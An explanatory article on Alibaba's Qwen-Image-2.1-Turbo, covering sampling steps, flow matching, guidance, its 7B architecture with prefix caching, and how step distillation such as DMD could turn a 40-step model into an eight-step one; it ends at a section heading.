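# Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo: Alibaba's eight-step image generation and editing model

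## What is Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, and what is a sampling step?

Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo is an AI model that makes images from written descriptions and edits existing ones according to written instructions. The Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, published its weights in October 2026 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Weights, or parameters, are the learned numbers that determine what a neural network does, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on a suitable machine. Turbo is a faster version of Qwen-Image-2.1, which the team had released the month before, and has the same 7-billion-parameter design. A sampling step, or denoising step, is one update that moves a noisy image closer to a finished one. Qwen-Image-2.1 takes 40 steps by default to make a picture, and Turbo takes eight.

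Qwen tags Turbo on Hugging Face for both generation and editing, and offers it under a research licence. In *Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro 和 Turbo API 上线千问 AI 平台*, 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews on 11 October that the weights were now open, and that the team had shortened denoising to eight steps for both tasks while keeping 2K output (roughly 2,048 pixels a side). Qwen has said little about how it trained the model, so outsiders have to infer this from related published models and their own measurements.

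Those related models go back fourteen months. Qwen released the first Qwen-Image, with 20 billion parameters, on 4 August 2025 and a separate editing model two weeks later. Qwen-Image-2.0 came out in February 2026, according to Everypixel's *Qwen Image 2.0*. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it combined generation and editing in one model of 7 billion parameters, about a third of the earlier size. The team's *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) followed in May. Qwen-Image-3.0 came out in July, but the team didn't publish its weights. Qwen-Image-2.1 is newer than 3.0, despite its number. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) announced it on 21 September, with a 7-billion-parameter visual component, support for transparent images, and the ability to combine up to ten reference images. Turbo came out about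 three weeks later.

### Latents and noise

Models of this kind operate mostly on a compressed version of the picture. An autoencoder has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called its latent, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. Shirvani (2026) explains in *Image Generation Models* that in early autoencoders, a latent picked at random often decoded to something meaningless. The variational autoencoder (VAE) adds a training penalty that pushes the latents towards a regular, bell-shaped distribution, which leaves fewer gaps between the meaningful ones.

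The VAE in Qwen-Image-2.0 shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 16 and keeps 64 numbers at each remaining position, according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*. For a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, the latent is a 128 by 128 grid holding about 1.05 million numbers, a twelfth of the picture's roughly 12.6 million colour values. The decoder turns the latent back into pixels once, after the last sampling step.

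Sampling begins with a latent grid filled with noise, which here means independent random draws from a bell curve. A different set of draws gives a different picture for the same prompt. At each step, the network conditions its prediction on the prompt. For editing, it also conditions on the reference images, and the sampling loop is otherwise the same.

### The direction from noise to image

To turn noise into a picture, the network has to have learned which way to push the numbers. The Qwen-Image models learn this by flow matching, which means training a network to predict the direction that carries noise to an image. Training starts from the latent of a real image, x, and a grid of noise of the same size, ε, and mixes the two:

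y = (1 − τ)x + τε

The noise level τ runs from 0 to 1. The mixture y is the clean latent at τ = 0 and pure noise at τ = 1. At values in between, y lies on the straight line joining the two. The notation comes from *eDMD*, by Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), who trained their own four-step version of Qwen-Image-2.1.

If one of the million numbers has a clean value x of 0.8 and the noise ε drawn for it is −1.2, the mixture y is 0.3 at τ = 0.25 and −0.7 at τ = 0.75. As τ increases, y changes at a constant rate, ε − x, which is −2.0 here and is called the direction. The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the prompt, and outputs a guess v at the direction. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared difference between v and ε − x over many images, noise draws and noise levels.

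(The sign is a matter of convention. In *Qwen ImageTechnicalReport*, an outside summary of the first model's technical report, time runs the other way, from noise at 0 to the clean latent at 1, and the target is clean minus noise. The line is the same.)

At every sampling step, the predicted direction also implies an estimate of the final image, though early estimates may be poor. Rearranging the formula gives x = y − τ(ε − x), so subtracting τv from the current mixture yields the network's estimate of the finished latent. In the example, −0.7 − 0.75 × (−2.0) = 0.8, the value we started from.

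The clean image is available during training but not during sampling, so the sampler starts from noise at τ = 1 and relies on the network's predictions to reach τ = 0. The simplest method is an Euler step, in which the network predicts a direction at the current point and the sampler moves along it in a straight line to the next noise level.

new y = y − (τ − new τ) × v

Then the network runs again at the new point, and so on until τ reaches 0. If the steps are equal, each step lowers the noise level by 0.025 in a 40-step run and by 0.125 in an eight-step run. The steps can also be unequal. The model card *Qwen Image Flash bf16*, for a four-step image model, lists the noise levels 1.0, 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.0, so the last step lowers the noise level by 0.5, half the total. According to the card, using a different schedule degrades the output because the model was trained on these levels.

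### Guidance and function evaluations

A sampling step runs the image network once or twice, so the number of steps doesn't fully determine the amount of computation. Each run is called a function evaluation, and computation is measured by the number of function evaluations (NFE). A second run is usually for classifier-free guidance (CFG), which strengthens the prompt's effect on the picture.

With guidance on, the network makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt ("cond", for conditional) and one without it ("uncond"). The sampler combines them:

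prediction = uncond + w(cond − uncond)

The bracket is the change the prompt makes to the prediction, and the weight w sets how much of that change to apply. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the unconditional terms cancel, leaving only the prompted prediction. Values above 1 are used to push the result past the prompted prediction. For example, if the network predicts 0.2 for some number without the prompt and 0.5 with it, w = 4 gives 1.4.

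One network can make both predictions if some of its training examples omit the prompt. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* lists an "unconditional dropout" of 0.1 for every stage from pre-training to fine-tuning, so about one training example in ten came without its condition. At sampling time, a user can supply a blank or "negative" prompt for the second prediction. The sample code for the first Qwen-Image uses a single space.

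At w = 1 the unconditional prediction cancels out, so each step needs only one evaluation. Qwen-Image-2.1 normally runs this way. Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1*, a guide from a group that publishes compressed versions of open models, gives 40 steps with guidance disabled as the baseline in Diffusers, a standard software library for image models. *UniEvo-VL* (2026), a paper on training models to improve themselves, lowered its guidance weight from 4 to 1 when it moved from an older Qwen-Image model to 2.1, explaining that the official pipeline is meant for sampling without guidance.

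Settings vary with the software, though. For stable-diffusion.cpp, another program that runs the model, Unsloth lists 20 steps and a guidance weight of 6, which means half as many steps but twice the computation per step.

| Model and software | Steps | Guidance weight w | Evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Qwen-Image, sample code | 50 | 4 | 100 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1, Diffusers | 40 | 1 (off) | 40 |
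| Qwen-Image-2.1, stable-diffusion.cpp | 20 | 6 | 40 |
| Turbo | 8 | 1 (off), presumably | 8 |

The "presumably" in the last row marks an inference. Turbo's page lists a software pipeline named after Qwen-Image-2.1, and since the 40-step model's pipeline is guidance-free, Turbo's likely is too. If so, Turbo cuts the number of network runs to a fifth. The cut would be tenfold only if the 40-step model used guidance, which its default settings do not. Some other few-step models save on both steps and guidance because they replace a guided teacher. The *Qwen Image Flash bf16* card, for instance, explains that its four-step model already learned the effect of guidance in training, so turning guidance on doubles the evaluations without any benefit.

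### Why not just run the ordinary model for eight steps?

Alibaba needed to publish a second set of weights even though anyone can change the number of steps. The path from noise to image is curved, and with fewer steps, each straight step is longer and strays from the curve.

The predicted direction changes during sampling, even though the training mixtures lie on straight lines. In the example above, the direction was −2.0 all the way along, so a single step from the noise would have landed exactly right: −1.2 − 1 × (−2.0) = 0.8. But that direction came from a known pair of image and noise, and no such pair exists during sampling. A given noisy grid is compatible with many different images, and a network trained on squared error does best by predicting the average of the directions that lead to them. At τ = 1 the grid holds no information about the picture, so the implied guess is the average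 of every image that fits the prompt, which is a blur. As the noise level falls, fewer images remain compatible, the average sharpens, and the direction changes. Zhao and colleagues likewise observe that, in the large models that others learn from, a single prediction can average over several plausible outputs and lose fine detail, while many steps in a row recover it.

The effect appears even in a data set small enough to work through by hand. Suppose there are only two "images", the numbers +1 and −1, and they are equally common. A perfect network would then estimate the clean value as tanh((1 − τ)y/τ²), where tanh is a smooth function that runs from −1 to +1. The true path from a starting noise value of 0.5 ends at +1.

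With one step, the sampler lands on 0. That is the average of the two images and not a member of the data set. With two equal steps it first moves to 0.25, where the estimate of the clean value has risen to 0.46, and the second step lands on 0.46. This is better, but there is still no such image. With four steps it ends at 1.00, correct to two decimals. The network was perfect in all three cases, and only the length of the steps differed. (Nobody should conclude that four steps are enough for photographs. A real prompt leaves open far more than one choice between two numbers.)

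Euler's method shows the same loss on a standard textbook equation, x′ = x, where x now stands for any quantity that grows at a rate equal to its own size. If x is 1 at time 0, its exact value at time 1 is e, about 2.718. Each Euler step holds the growth rate fixed at its value at the start of that step, so each of n equal steps multiplies x by 1 + 1/n.

| Steps | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.685 | 1.2% |
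| 8 | 2.566 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 2.000 | 26.4% |

The growth rate rises during every step, but the method uses the rate from the start of the step throughout. Each step therefore adds too little, and later steps build on the shortfall. For steps this short, the error is roughly proportional to the step length. Going from 40 steps to eight makes each step five times longer and the error about 4.6 times larger.

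This is an analogy for error along a curved path and does not measure image quality. The 5.6% in the table does not mean that an eight-step picture is 5.6% wrong. How much long steps damage a picture depends on how sharply the paths bend, where the schedule places the steps, and whether a viewer would notice the difference.

A model meant for eight steps needs its own weights because the 40-step network predicts the direction at the current point, which works well for a short step but poorly for a long one. A few-step network has to learn predictions that still lead to a good picture when the sampler takes long steps. The usual training method is step distillation, in which a student model learns to reach in a few steps the quality that its teacher reaches in many.

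## What is the 7B architecture that Turbo shares with Qwen-Image-2.1?

Step distillation changes a network's weights but usually not its structure, and Turbo's structure seems to be unchanged. It shares the 40-step model's 7-billion-parameter design and Diffusers pipeline, so most of what describes that model's structure also applies to Turbo.

When a user uploads a photograph of a mug and types "put this mug on a wet stone wall at dusk", three networks handle the request. An encoder converts the words and the photograph into vectors (lists of numbers). A diffusion transformer (DiT), the network that predicts the direction at each sampling step, uses those vectors to turn noise into a finished latent. The VAE's decoder then converts the latent into pixels. The encoder and the decoder each run once per picture, while the transformer runs at every step.

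### From prompt to pixels

The encoder is Qwen3-VL 8B, a language model that accepts images as well as text. It has 36 layers, according to *Chimera Learns to Draw*, a November 2026 Design & Reuse article by two engineers at the chip designer Quadric, who ran Qwen-Image-2.1 on their company's simulated processors. The image model uses the vectors that the encoder computes for each token (a word or piece of a word), instead of having it write a reply as a chatbot would. These vectors depend on context, so "mug" gets a different one in "a mug of tea" than in "a mug shot".

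The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.0 doubles compression and cuts generation steps from 40 to 4* reports that, at least in the previous version, Qwen kept the weights of this encoder, Qwen3-VL, frozen during training, so the transformer had to learn to use the encoder's vectors unchanged.

The photograph of the mug enters the model by two routes. When Qwen (2025) released its first editing model, it explained that the input image goes to the vision-language model for control over meaning and to the VAE's encoder for control over appearance. Roughly, the vision-language model conveys that the picture shows a white mug with a handle, and the encoder conveys the exact white and the chip in the rim. The Decoder describes a diagram of Qwen-Image-2.0 with the same two routes, and 2.1 very likely inherits them.

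The transformer also works on tokens, but each image token represents a small square of the picture. In Qwen-Image-2.1, each token is a vector of 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. The first Qwen-Image had more layers but shorter vectors. Its Hugging Face documentation, *QwenImageTransformer2DModel*, lists 60 layers and 24 attention heads of 128 numbers each, or 3,072 numbers per token.

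The 32 layers are single-stream, meaning that text and image tokens go through the same weights. A dual-stream design has separate weights for text and images. The two main parts of each layer are attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which then processes each token separately.

For Qwen-Image-2.0, the team changed the feed-forward block to SwiGLU, in which one path acts as a gate on another. If the gating path produces 2.0, a smooth function turns that into 1.76. The block multiplies this by the value on the other path, so 0.5 becomes 0.88. If the gating path produces −4.0, the function returns −0.07 and almost nothing gets through.

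Each layer also has to account for the noise level, because a good prediction for near-pure noise is a poor one for an almost finished picture. The Quadric engineers note that the current timestep modulates every layer. The Decoder reports that the original Qwen-Image multiplied the signal by a learned factor and then added a learned offset, and that version 2.0 kept only the multiplication. This is probably the same timestep modulation. Qwen-Image-2.1 came out seven months after 2.0 with a transformer of the same size, so it presumably keeps both changes.

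The VAE's decoder, which finishes the job, is a stack of convolutions, which combine neighbouring values, and upsamplers, which enlarge the grid.

### What "7B" counts

The 7 billion figure counts only the parameters of the transformer, which is the model's denoiser. Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces Hugging Face's announcement of support for Qwen-Image-2.1, gives 7 billion as the size of the "visual generation component". Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, a download page for a compressed copy, notes that the file contains only the denoiser and that users also need the VAE and the Qwen3-VL encoder. Unsloth's 8-bit versions, which store most weights in one byte each, take up 7.1 to 7.3 gigabytes, which is consistent with 7 billion parameters.

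The 7B model and the 8-billion-parameter encoder together have about 15 billion parameters, not counting the VAE, which is probably small. Turbo should have the same total, since generating an image with it also requires all three parts.

The headline size of the first Qwen-Image also left out the encoder. NVIDIA breaks that model down into a 20-billion-parameter transformer, a 7-billion-parameter encoder and a 127-million-parameter VAE, for a total of about 27.1 billion. In Qwen-Image-2.1, the transformer is almost two-thirds smaller, but the complete system is only about 45% smaller because the encoder grew slightly. The encoder, which processes the request, now accounts for more than half of the parameters.

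### How many tokens does a picture take?

Attention compares tokens in pairs, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples the comparisons. The number of image tokens depends on how much the VAE shrinks the image and on the patch size, which is how many positions of the shrunken grid the transformer groups into one token.

If Qwen-Image-2.1 keeps the VAE of version 2.0, which shrinks each side of an image 16-fold, a 2,048 × 2,048 pixel image becomes a 128 × 128 grid. That is 16,384 tokens if each grid position is a token, or 4,096 if each two-by-two patch is. The first Qwen-Image used two-by-two patches, though with a different VAE.

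Unsloth advises users of 2.1 to choose image dimensions divisible by 32. A 16-fold VAE followed by two-by-two patches would need multiples of 32, whereas one token per position would need only multiples of 16. So 4,096 tokens looks like the better guess, but the rule could have another origin, such as a software convention, and the estimate also assumes that the VAE hasn't changed. A token is unlikely to cover more than 32 pixels a side, because one of Qwen's standard widths is 2,400 pixels, which is divisible by 32 but not by 64.

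The table shows Qwen's main output sizes for 2.1, as listed by Unsloth, and the token count under each assumption. The portrait versions swap width and height.

| Shape | Size in pixels | Millions of pixels | Tokens, if each covers 32 × 32 pixels | Tokens, if each covers 16 × 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2048 × 2048 | 4.19 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
| 4:3 | 2400 × 1792 | 4.30 | 4,200 | 16,800 |
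| 3:2 | 2528 × 1696 | 4.29 | 4,187 | 16,748 |
| 16:9 | 2752 × 1536 | 4.23 | 4,128 | 16,512 |

The pixel counts differ by less than 3%, so a wide picture takes about as much computation to generate as a square one. Rounding to multiples of 32 changes the proportions slightly, so the "16:9" size is 1.79 to 1 instead of 1.78 to 1.

Qwen's page for Turbo has its own section on supported aspect ratios, and since Turbo also produces 2K images, the two models probably share this list. Unsloth's application limits each side to 2,048 pixels, which excludes every standard size except the square. Unsloth suggests starting at 1024 × 1024, which needs a quarter as many tokens as the full-size square.

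### Mixed-granularity attention

Image tokens, prompt tokens and reference-image tokens all meet in the attention part of each layer. For every token, the layer computes three vectors called the query, the key and the value. To update token i, it compares that token's query with the key of each token j and turns the matches into weights a that add up to 1. The result is a weighted average of the values:

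output of token i = sum over j of a(i, j) × value of j

with a(i, j) proportional to exp(query of i · key of j / √d), where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A token "attends to" another when its weight for that token is above zero. In full attention, every token attends to every other. A mask rules out chosen pairs by setting their weights to zero.

Qwen-Image-2.1 uses what Qwen calls mixed-granularity attention, which masks text and images differently. Text gets a token-level causal mask, as in ordinary language models, so each text token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Images get a chunk-level mask, so the tokens of one image attend to each other in both directions and to anything earlier in the sequence, but not to later chunks.

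The difference exists because sentences, unlike pictures, have a reading order. Under a token-by-token rule, the square at the top left of the mug couldn't use information from the one at the bottom right, so the two sides of the mug might not match.

The noisy image, which the model is generating, comes last in the sequence. It attends to the prompt and the reference images, but they don't attend to it.

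A small example shows why the order matters. Two prompt tokens have values 1 and 3, and the one noisy image token after them has value 5 at the first sampling step and 2 at the second. For simplicity, each token attends equally to every token it is allowed to attend to.

| Token | Full attention, step 1 | Full attention, step 2 | Masked, step 1 | Masked, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt token | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
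| Second prompt token | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Noisy image token | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

With full attention, the change in the noisy token alters the first layer's results for the prompt tokens, even though the prompt is the same. The mask prevents this, so those results are identical at both steps. The second layer computes the prompt's keys and values from them, so the keys and values don't change either, and the same holds through all 32 layers.

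### The prefix cache

Since those results stay the same, the software can compute them once and reuse them. The prompt and reference images form the prefix of the sequence, and the prefix cache stores their keys and values for every layer. At later steps, only the noisy image's tokens go through the transformer. Each layer compares these tokens' queries with both the stored keys and the noisy image's new keys.

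With full attention, this shortcut would change the output. The context would be different at every step, and stored values from step 1 would be out of date by step 2. (The Qwen3-VL encoder runs only once in either design, since the noisy image isn't part of its input. What the cache avoids is the transformer's own repeated processing of the encoder's vectors and the reference latents.)

Besides the mask, an exact cache requires the prefix to get either a fixed noise level or none at all. If the layers scaled the prefix tokens by a factor that depended on the current noise level, the tokens' keys and values would still change from step to step. So the timestep modulation that the Quadric engineers mention presumably varies only for the noisy tokens.

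They also write in Design & Reuse that text and image tokens "attend to each other in every layer". Read literally, this describes full attention, which is harder to reconcile with Qwen's account. But the sentence comes from a short overview in an article about chips, and it may only mean that the two kinds of token share the same attention layers. Qwen's description of its own mask is more specific, so it is preferable.

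The cache saves the most work when the prefix is long. Ten reference images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels have 2.5 times as many pixels as one 2,048 by 2,048 output, so they should produce about 2.5 times as many tokens. If the output's tokens count as 1 unit and the prompt is short enough to ignore, eight steps process 8 × 3.5 = 28 units without a cache and 2.5 + 8 = 10.5 with one. Over 40 steps, the totals are 140 and 42.5. The cache removes a somewhat larger share of the tokens processed in the 40-step model because that model reuses it 39 times, while Turbo reuses it seven times. The share of time saved will differ from the share of tokens saved, because the noisy tokens still have to be compared with all the stored keys.

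A short prompt with no reference images leaves little to save, because a sentence might be only 20 or 30 tokens, while the picture takes thousands.

The mask has a drawback in Qwen-Image-2.1, because it fixes the text tokens from the start and the image tokens can only draw on an unchanging description. In a network with full attention, the tokens for "wet stone wall" can adjust as the wall takes shape, for example by shifting towards the part of the description that is still missing. Measuring how much the mask reduces image quality, if at all, would require comparing two models that differ only in their masks.

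### What changes when the model edits

The transformer edits an image the same way it generates one, but with a longer prefix. The output still starts as noise, and the noisy tokens attend to the mug's reference tokens as the new image forms.

The model therefore redraws the whole image, including the parts the user wanted to keep. If the user asks to replace the wall behind the mug, the network also generates a new mug to match the reference, so small details such as lettering can change. The VAE route helps preserve them because it carries fine visual detail that a summary of the picture's meaning would lose. 杨 reports that Qwen worked on this in 2.1, which is better at preserving a person's facial identity and is meant to keep the text, texture and shape of products intact.

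Version 2.1 accepts up to ten reference images, which might show a person, a jacket and a room to combine into one scene. Users can also show the model where to make a change by circling an area, painting over it or supplying a separate mask, according to 杨. This mask is an image that marks which pixels the edit should affect, and is unrelated to the attention mask. Circles and brushstrokes can be part of the reference picture, so the model may be able to interpret them much as it interprets any other content, while a separate mask is an additional input.

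Even when a user marks an area to edit, the model may still change the rest of the image. Software can undo those changes by copying the original pixels back outside the marked area, but the join may be visible.

### Transparent images

Ordinary pictures have three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. An RGBA picture has a fourth, called alpha, for opacity, which runs from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque). When a designer places the picture on a background, the software blends the two:

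visible colour = alpha × picture colour + (1 − alpha) × background colour

A white highlight on a glass, with brightness 1.0 and alpha 0.25, has a brightness of 0.25 on a black page and 0.625 on a mid-grey page of brightness 0.5. Intermediate alpha values make glass, smoke and loose hair look right on a new background. A cut-out that only keeps or deletes each pixel can't produce them.

According to the Diffusers notes reproduced by Releasebot, Qwen-Image-2.1 produces RGBA images natively. It generates opacity along with the colours, so users don't need a separate program to remove the background. The decoder must therefore produce four numbers per pixel instead of three, and the latent must also encode opacity.

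### Which of these features does Turbo have?

Qwen's page for Turbo has instructions for text-to-image generation and editing, and its showcase includes transparent images, portraits, human poses and posters. The evidence that Turbo supports multiple references and marked regions is less direct. 杨 attributes both features to "the Qwen-Image-2.1 model" before discussing Turbo separately, and that phrase could mean the whole 2.1 family or only the 40-step version.

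| Feature | 40-step model | Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image at 2K | Documented | Documented |
| Editing from an instruction | Documented | Documented |
| Transparent output | Documented | In Qwen's showcase |
| Up to ten reference images | Documented | Plausible, as the architecture is the same |
| Circled, painted or masked regions | Documented | Plausible, as the architecture is the same |

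Turbo can accept the same inputs as Qwen-Image-2.1 because they share an architecture, in which extra reference images only lengthen the prefix. How well Turbo handles those images depends on its training. If Qwen distilled it mostly on prompts with one reference image or none, it could still run with ten but combine them poorly in eight steps. The software running the model must also support reference images. Unsloth's application, for example, initially offered even the 40-step model for text-to-image generation only.

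## How can a 40-step model be trained to work in eight?

Qwen doesn't appear to have named the method it used to train Turbo. The headings on Qwen's model page cover installation, use and sample pictures, and 杨's account of the launch gives the number of steps and the architecture but no training method. gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026) attributes the speed to step distillation but cites no statement from Qwen. This is a reasonable inference, since distillation is the usual way to make a few-step model.

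The most likely method is distribution matching distillation (DMD), which trains the student to produce the same range of pictures as its teacher without following the teacher's path from noise to image. The Qwen team used DMD on Qwen-Image-2.0, whose transformer is the same size as Turbo's. According to their model cards, two similar eight-step models also used it. Alibaba made the fast version of its 6-billion-parameter Z-Image with a variant called Decoupled DMD. Baidu used DMD and reinforcement learning for ERNIE-Image-Turbo, which takes eight steps where the original typically takes 50. Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo could still have come from another method, or from a mixture.

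### Copying the teacher's path

Trajectory methods train the student to produce the same result as the teacher from the same starting noise. DiffSynth-Studio's *End-to-End Direct Distillation Acceleration (Deprecated)*, a page of training-toolkit documentation, describes the simplest version. The teacher makes a picture in 50 steps with a guidance weight of 4, and the student makes one from the same prompt and noise in four steps without guidance. Training then reduces the average squared difference between the two pictures. The toolkit's developers distilled the first Qwen-Image this way. The method takes a lot of compute because the teacher's 50 guided steps require 100 function evaluations and produce only one target.

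Progressive distillation breaks the task into rounds, in each of which the student learns to cover two of the teacher's steps in one. Suppose the teacher takes two steps of 0.025 and, for one of the numbers representing the image, predicts a direction of −2.0 and then −2.4. The student's target is the average, −2.2, because a single step of 0.05 in that direction reaches the same value. The trained student then becomes the teacher for the next round. Repeated halving takes 40 steps to 20, 10 and 5, so reaching exactly eight would require merging five steps at once or starting from another number, such as 64.

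A consistency model learns to jump from any point on the path between noise and a finished picture straight to the finished picture. Training adjusts the model so that jumps from two neighbouring points on the same path give the same result. Near the end of the path the picture is almost finished, so the correct result is nearly known. Because each point is trained to match its neighbour, the model learns the correct result for earlier and earlier points, back to pure noise.

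*Qwen-Image-Flash* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Qwen team and two universities, points out that copying a path can pass on the teacher's sampling errors and constrain the student too tightly. The earlier data set of two "images", +1 and −1, illustrates the second problem. A well-sampled teacher sends every noise value above zero to +1 and every value below zero to −1. A student that did the reverse would have an average squared error of 4, the maximum for these two images, yet it would produce both images flawlessly and in the right proportions. Someone who wants a good picture for a prompt has little reason to care which noise produced it.

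DMD doesn't require the student to match its teacher picture by picture. In *A Better Critic Matters for Distribution Matching Distillation* (2026), four-step students of the image model FLUX.2 lay out their pictures differently from their teachers, even with the same prompt and starting noise. If Qwen used DMD, Turbo's layouts may also differ from the 40-step model's, which wouldn't in itself be a defect.

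### How DMD corrects the student

Tianwei Yin and colleagues introduced the method in *One-step Diffusion with Distribution Matching Distillation* (2023). Let p be the distribution of the teacher's pictures, meaning which pictures it makes for a prompt and how often, and let q be the student's. DMD tries to reduce the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

KL(q‖p) = average over the student's pictures of log(q/p)

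A picture that the student makes four times as often as the teacher adds log 4, or about 1.39, each time it comes up. "Reverse" means that the average runs over the student's pictures rather than the teacher's, so the measure penalizes omissions only lightly. If the teacher makes +1 and −1 equally often and the student makes only +1, the reverse divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, whereas averaging over the teacher's pictures would make it infinite. This light penalty for omissions is one reason distilled models can lose variety.

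Nobody can calculate q or p for a grid of a million numbers. But training only requires knowing which way to change the student, and two denoising networks can supply that. One round of training goes as follows, where "picture" means a latent.

1. The student turns noise into a picture x̂ for a prompt.
2. The training program mixes fresh noise ε into it at a random level τ, giving y = (1 − τ)x̂ + τε.
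3. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, predicts the clean picture from y.
4. The fake score model also predicts the clean picture from y.
5. The program subtracts the fake score model's prediction from the teacher's and adjusts the student's weights to move x̂ in the direction of the difference.

The fake score model is a denoiser like the teacher, but it trains on the student's pictures. It is called "fake" because those pictures are generated. If the student makes skin too smooth, the fake score model learns to predict smooth skin. Given the same noisy face, the teacher predicts skin with pores, so the difference between the two predictions is the missing pores.

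The added noise makes the two distributions overlap, so the teacher can make sensible predictions even when the student's pictures are unlike its own. The amount of noise also sets the scale of the comparison, because fine detail is hidden first and layout only when there is a lot of noise.

The teacher runs only once per round, or twice with guidance, because it never has to make a whole picture. DiffSynth-Studio's scheme takes 100 evaluations. The method also works without real images, as Zhao and colleagues showed by distilling Qwen-Image-2.1 and three other models.

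### The gradient

Zhao and colleagues write the correction as

∇θ KL(q_τ‖p_τ) = −((1 − τ)²/τ²) · E[(D_p − D_q) · ∂x̂/∂θ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The student's weights |
| ∇θ | The rate at which the divergence changes as each weight changes |
| q_τ and p_τ | The distributions of the student's and teacher's pictures after mixing with noise at level τ |
| E | The average over the student's pictures and the added noise |
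| D_p | The average clean picture that fits y, if the teacher's distribution is the source |
| D_q | The average clean picture that fits y, if the student's distribution is the source |
| ∂x̂/∂θ | The rate at which the student's picture changes as each weight changes |

The teacher supplies D_p, and the fake score model estimates D_q. Training moves the weights against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign, so x̂ moves along D_p − D_q.

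The factor in front comes from converting denoised pictures into scores. The score of a distribution is the direction in which log-probability rises fastest, and for noisy pictures from the teacher it equals ((1 − τ)D_p − y)/τ². The student's score has the same form, with D_q in place of D_p. Subtracting the student's score from the teacher's cancels y and leaves (1 − τ)(D_p − D_q)/τ². The other (1 − τ) arises because y contains x̂ multiplied by 1 − τ, so any change in x̂ is scaled by the same amount in y.

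Suppose, for example, that each output is a single number. The teacher's outputs follow N(0,1), a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the student's follow N(2,1). The student has a single weight θ, currently 2, and adds its starting noise to θ to produce its output x̂, so ∂x̂/∂θ = 1. The noise level τ is 0.5.

Under the teacher's distribution, the clean value and the noise vary equally around 0, so the best guess is that each contributes half of y. That gives 0.5x = 0.5y, so D_p = y. Under the student's distribution, y varies around 1 and the clean value around 2, so the same reasoning gives D_q = 2 + (y − 1) = y + 1. The difference D_p − D_q is −1 for every y, which points from the student's mean towards the teacher's.

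For example, if τ is 0.5, the student outputs 2.4 and the noise is −0.4, then y is 1.0. The teacher predicts 1.0 and the fake score model predicts 2.0. The factor (1 − τ)²/τ² is 1, so the gradient is −1 × (−1) × 1 = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, θ falls from 2 to 1.9.

| Student's mean | D_p | D_q | Correction, D_p − D_q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | y | y + 1 | −1 |
| 1 | y | y + 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | y | y | 0 |

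The correction shrinks as the student approaches the teacher and disappears when their distributions match. This requires the fake score model to track the student as it changes. If it kept predicting y + 1 after the student had reached 0, the correction would still be −1 and would push the student past its target. Training therefore alternates between updating the student and updating the fake score model. In *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a paper on an openly documented image model and its few-step version, the fake score model adapts faster than the student.

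The example also shows why the teacher isn't enough on its own. Suppose the student already matches the teacher and one of its outputs is 1.5. Mixing it half and half with noise gives a y of 0.75 on average, so the teacher's prediction also averages 0.75. Moving each output towards the teacher's prediction would pull them all towards 0, until the student produced nothing else. The fake score model also predicts y, so subtracting its prediction cancels the pull.

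Yin and colleagues saw this collapse in a small experiment with a two-peaked distribution. When they trained the student with only the teacher's score, every sample ended up at the nearest peak. Adding the fake score model spread the samples out, but they still missed the second peak. The student recovered both peaks only when they also added a loss for matching the teacher's outputs on a fixed set of noise–image pairs. This loss brings back some of the picture-by-picture copying.

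The factor (1 − τ)²/τ² is awkward in practice because it falls from 81 at τ = 0.1 to about 0.012 at τ = 0.9. Zhao and colleagues instead use a standard substitute, dividing the correction by the average gap between the student's picture and the teacher's prediction. The program adds the result to the student's picture and treats the sum as a fixed target. In the example, the gap is 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4, so the target is 2.4 − 1/1.4, or about 1.69.

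### From one step to eight

The original DMD student generated an image in one step, which tends to lose fine detail, so later versions let the student refine the image over more steps. *Improved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Image Synthesis* (2024), the follow-up known as DMD2, describes four-step students of SDXL. In the paper's comparisons, SDXL itself runs for 50 steps with guidance.

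For an eight-step student, the training program could pick one step at random, such as the fifth. The student runs its first four steps, then makes its fifth prediction. The formula used in ordinary sampling converts that prediction into a clean picture, x̂. The program then adds noise to x̂, compares the two predictions and corrects only the student's fifth prediction. Over many rounds, all eight steps are corrected. They share the same weights, but the network also takes the noise level as an input, so it can behave differently at each step.

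Running the first four steps gives the fifth step the kind of input it will receive in use, a half-finished picture that contains the student's own mistakes. Mixing the right amount of noise into a clean picture would take less computation, but a fifth step trained only on such pictures might not correct those mistakes. *LLaDA-Image* uses a four-step simulation of this kind to align training with use.

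A model that generates a picture in several steps predicts a clean picture at each step. DMD2 trains the fake score model on the predictions from all the steps, whereas Zhao and colleagues argue for training it on only the finished pictures.

A straightforward setup keeps three networks in memory: the student, the teacher and the fake score model. If each has 7 billion parameters, the total is 21 billion, not counting the encoder or the extra memory that training requires. *LLaDA-Image* reduces this by using one network as both the student and the fake score model, with a negative time value to select the second role. Users download only the finished student, so they don't need memory for the other networks.

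### Guidance does much of the work

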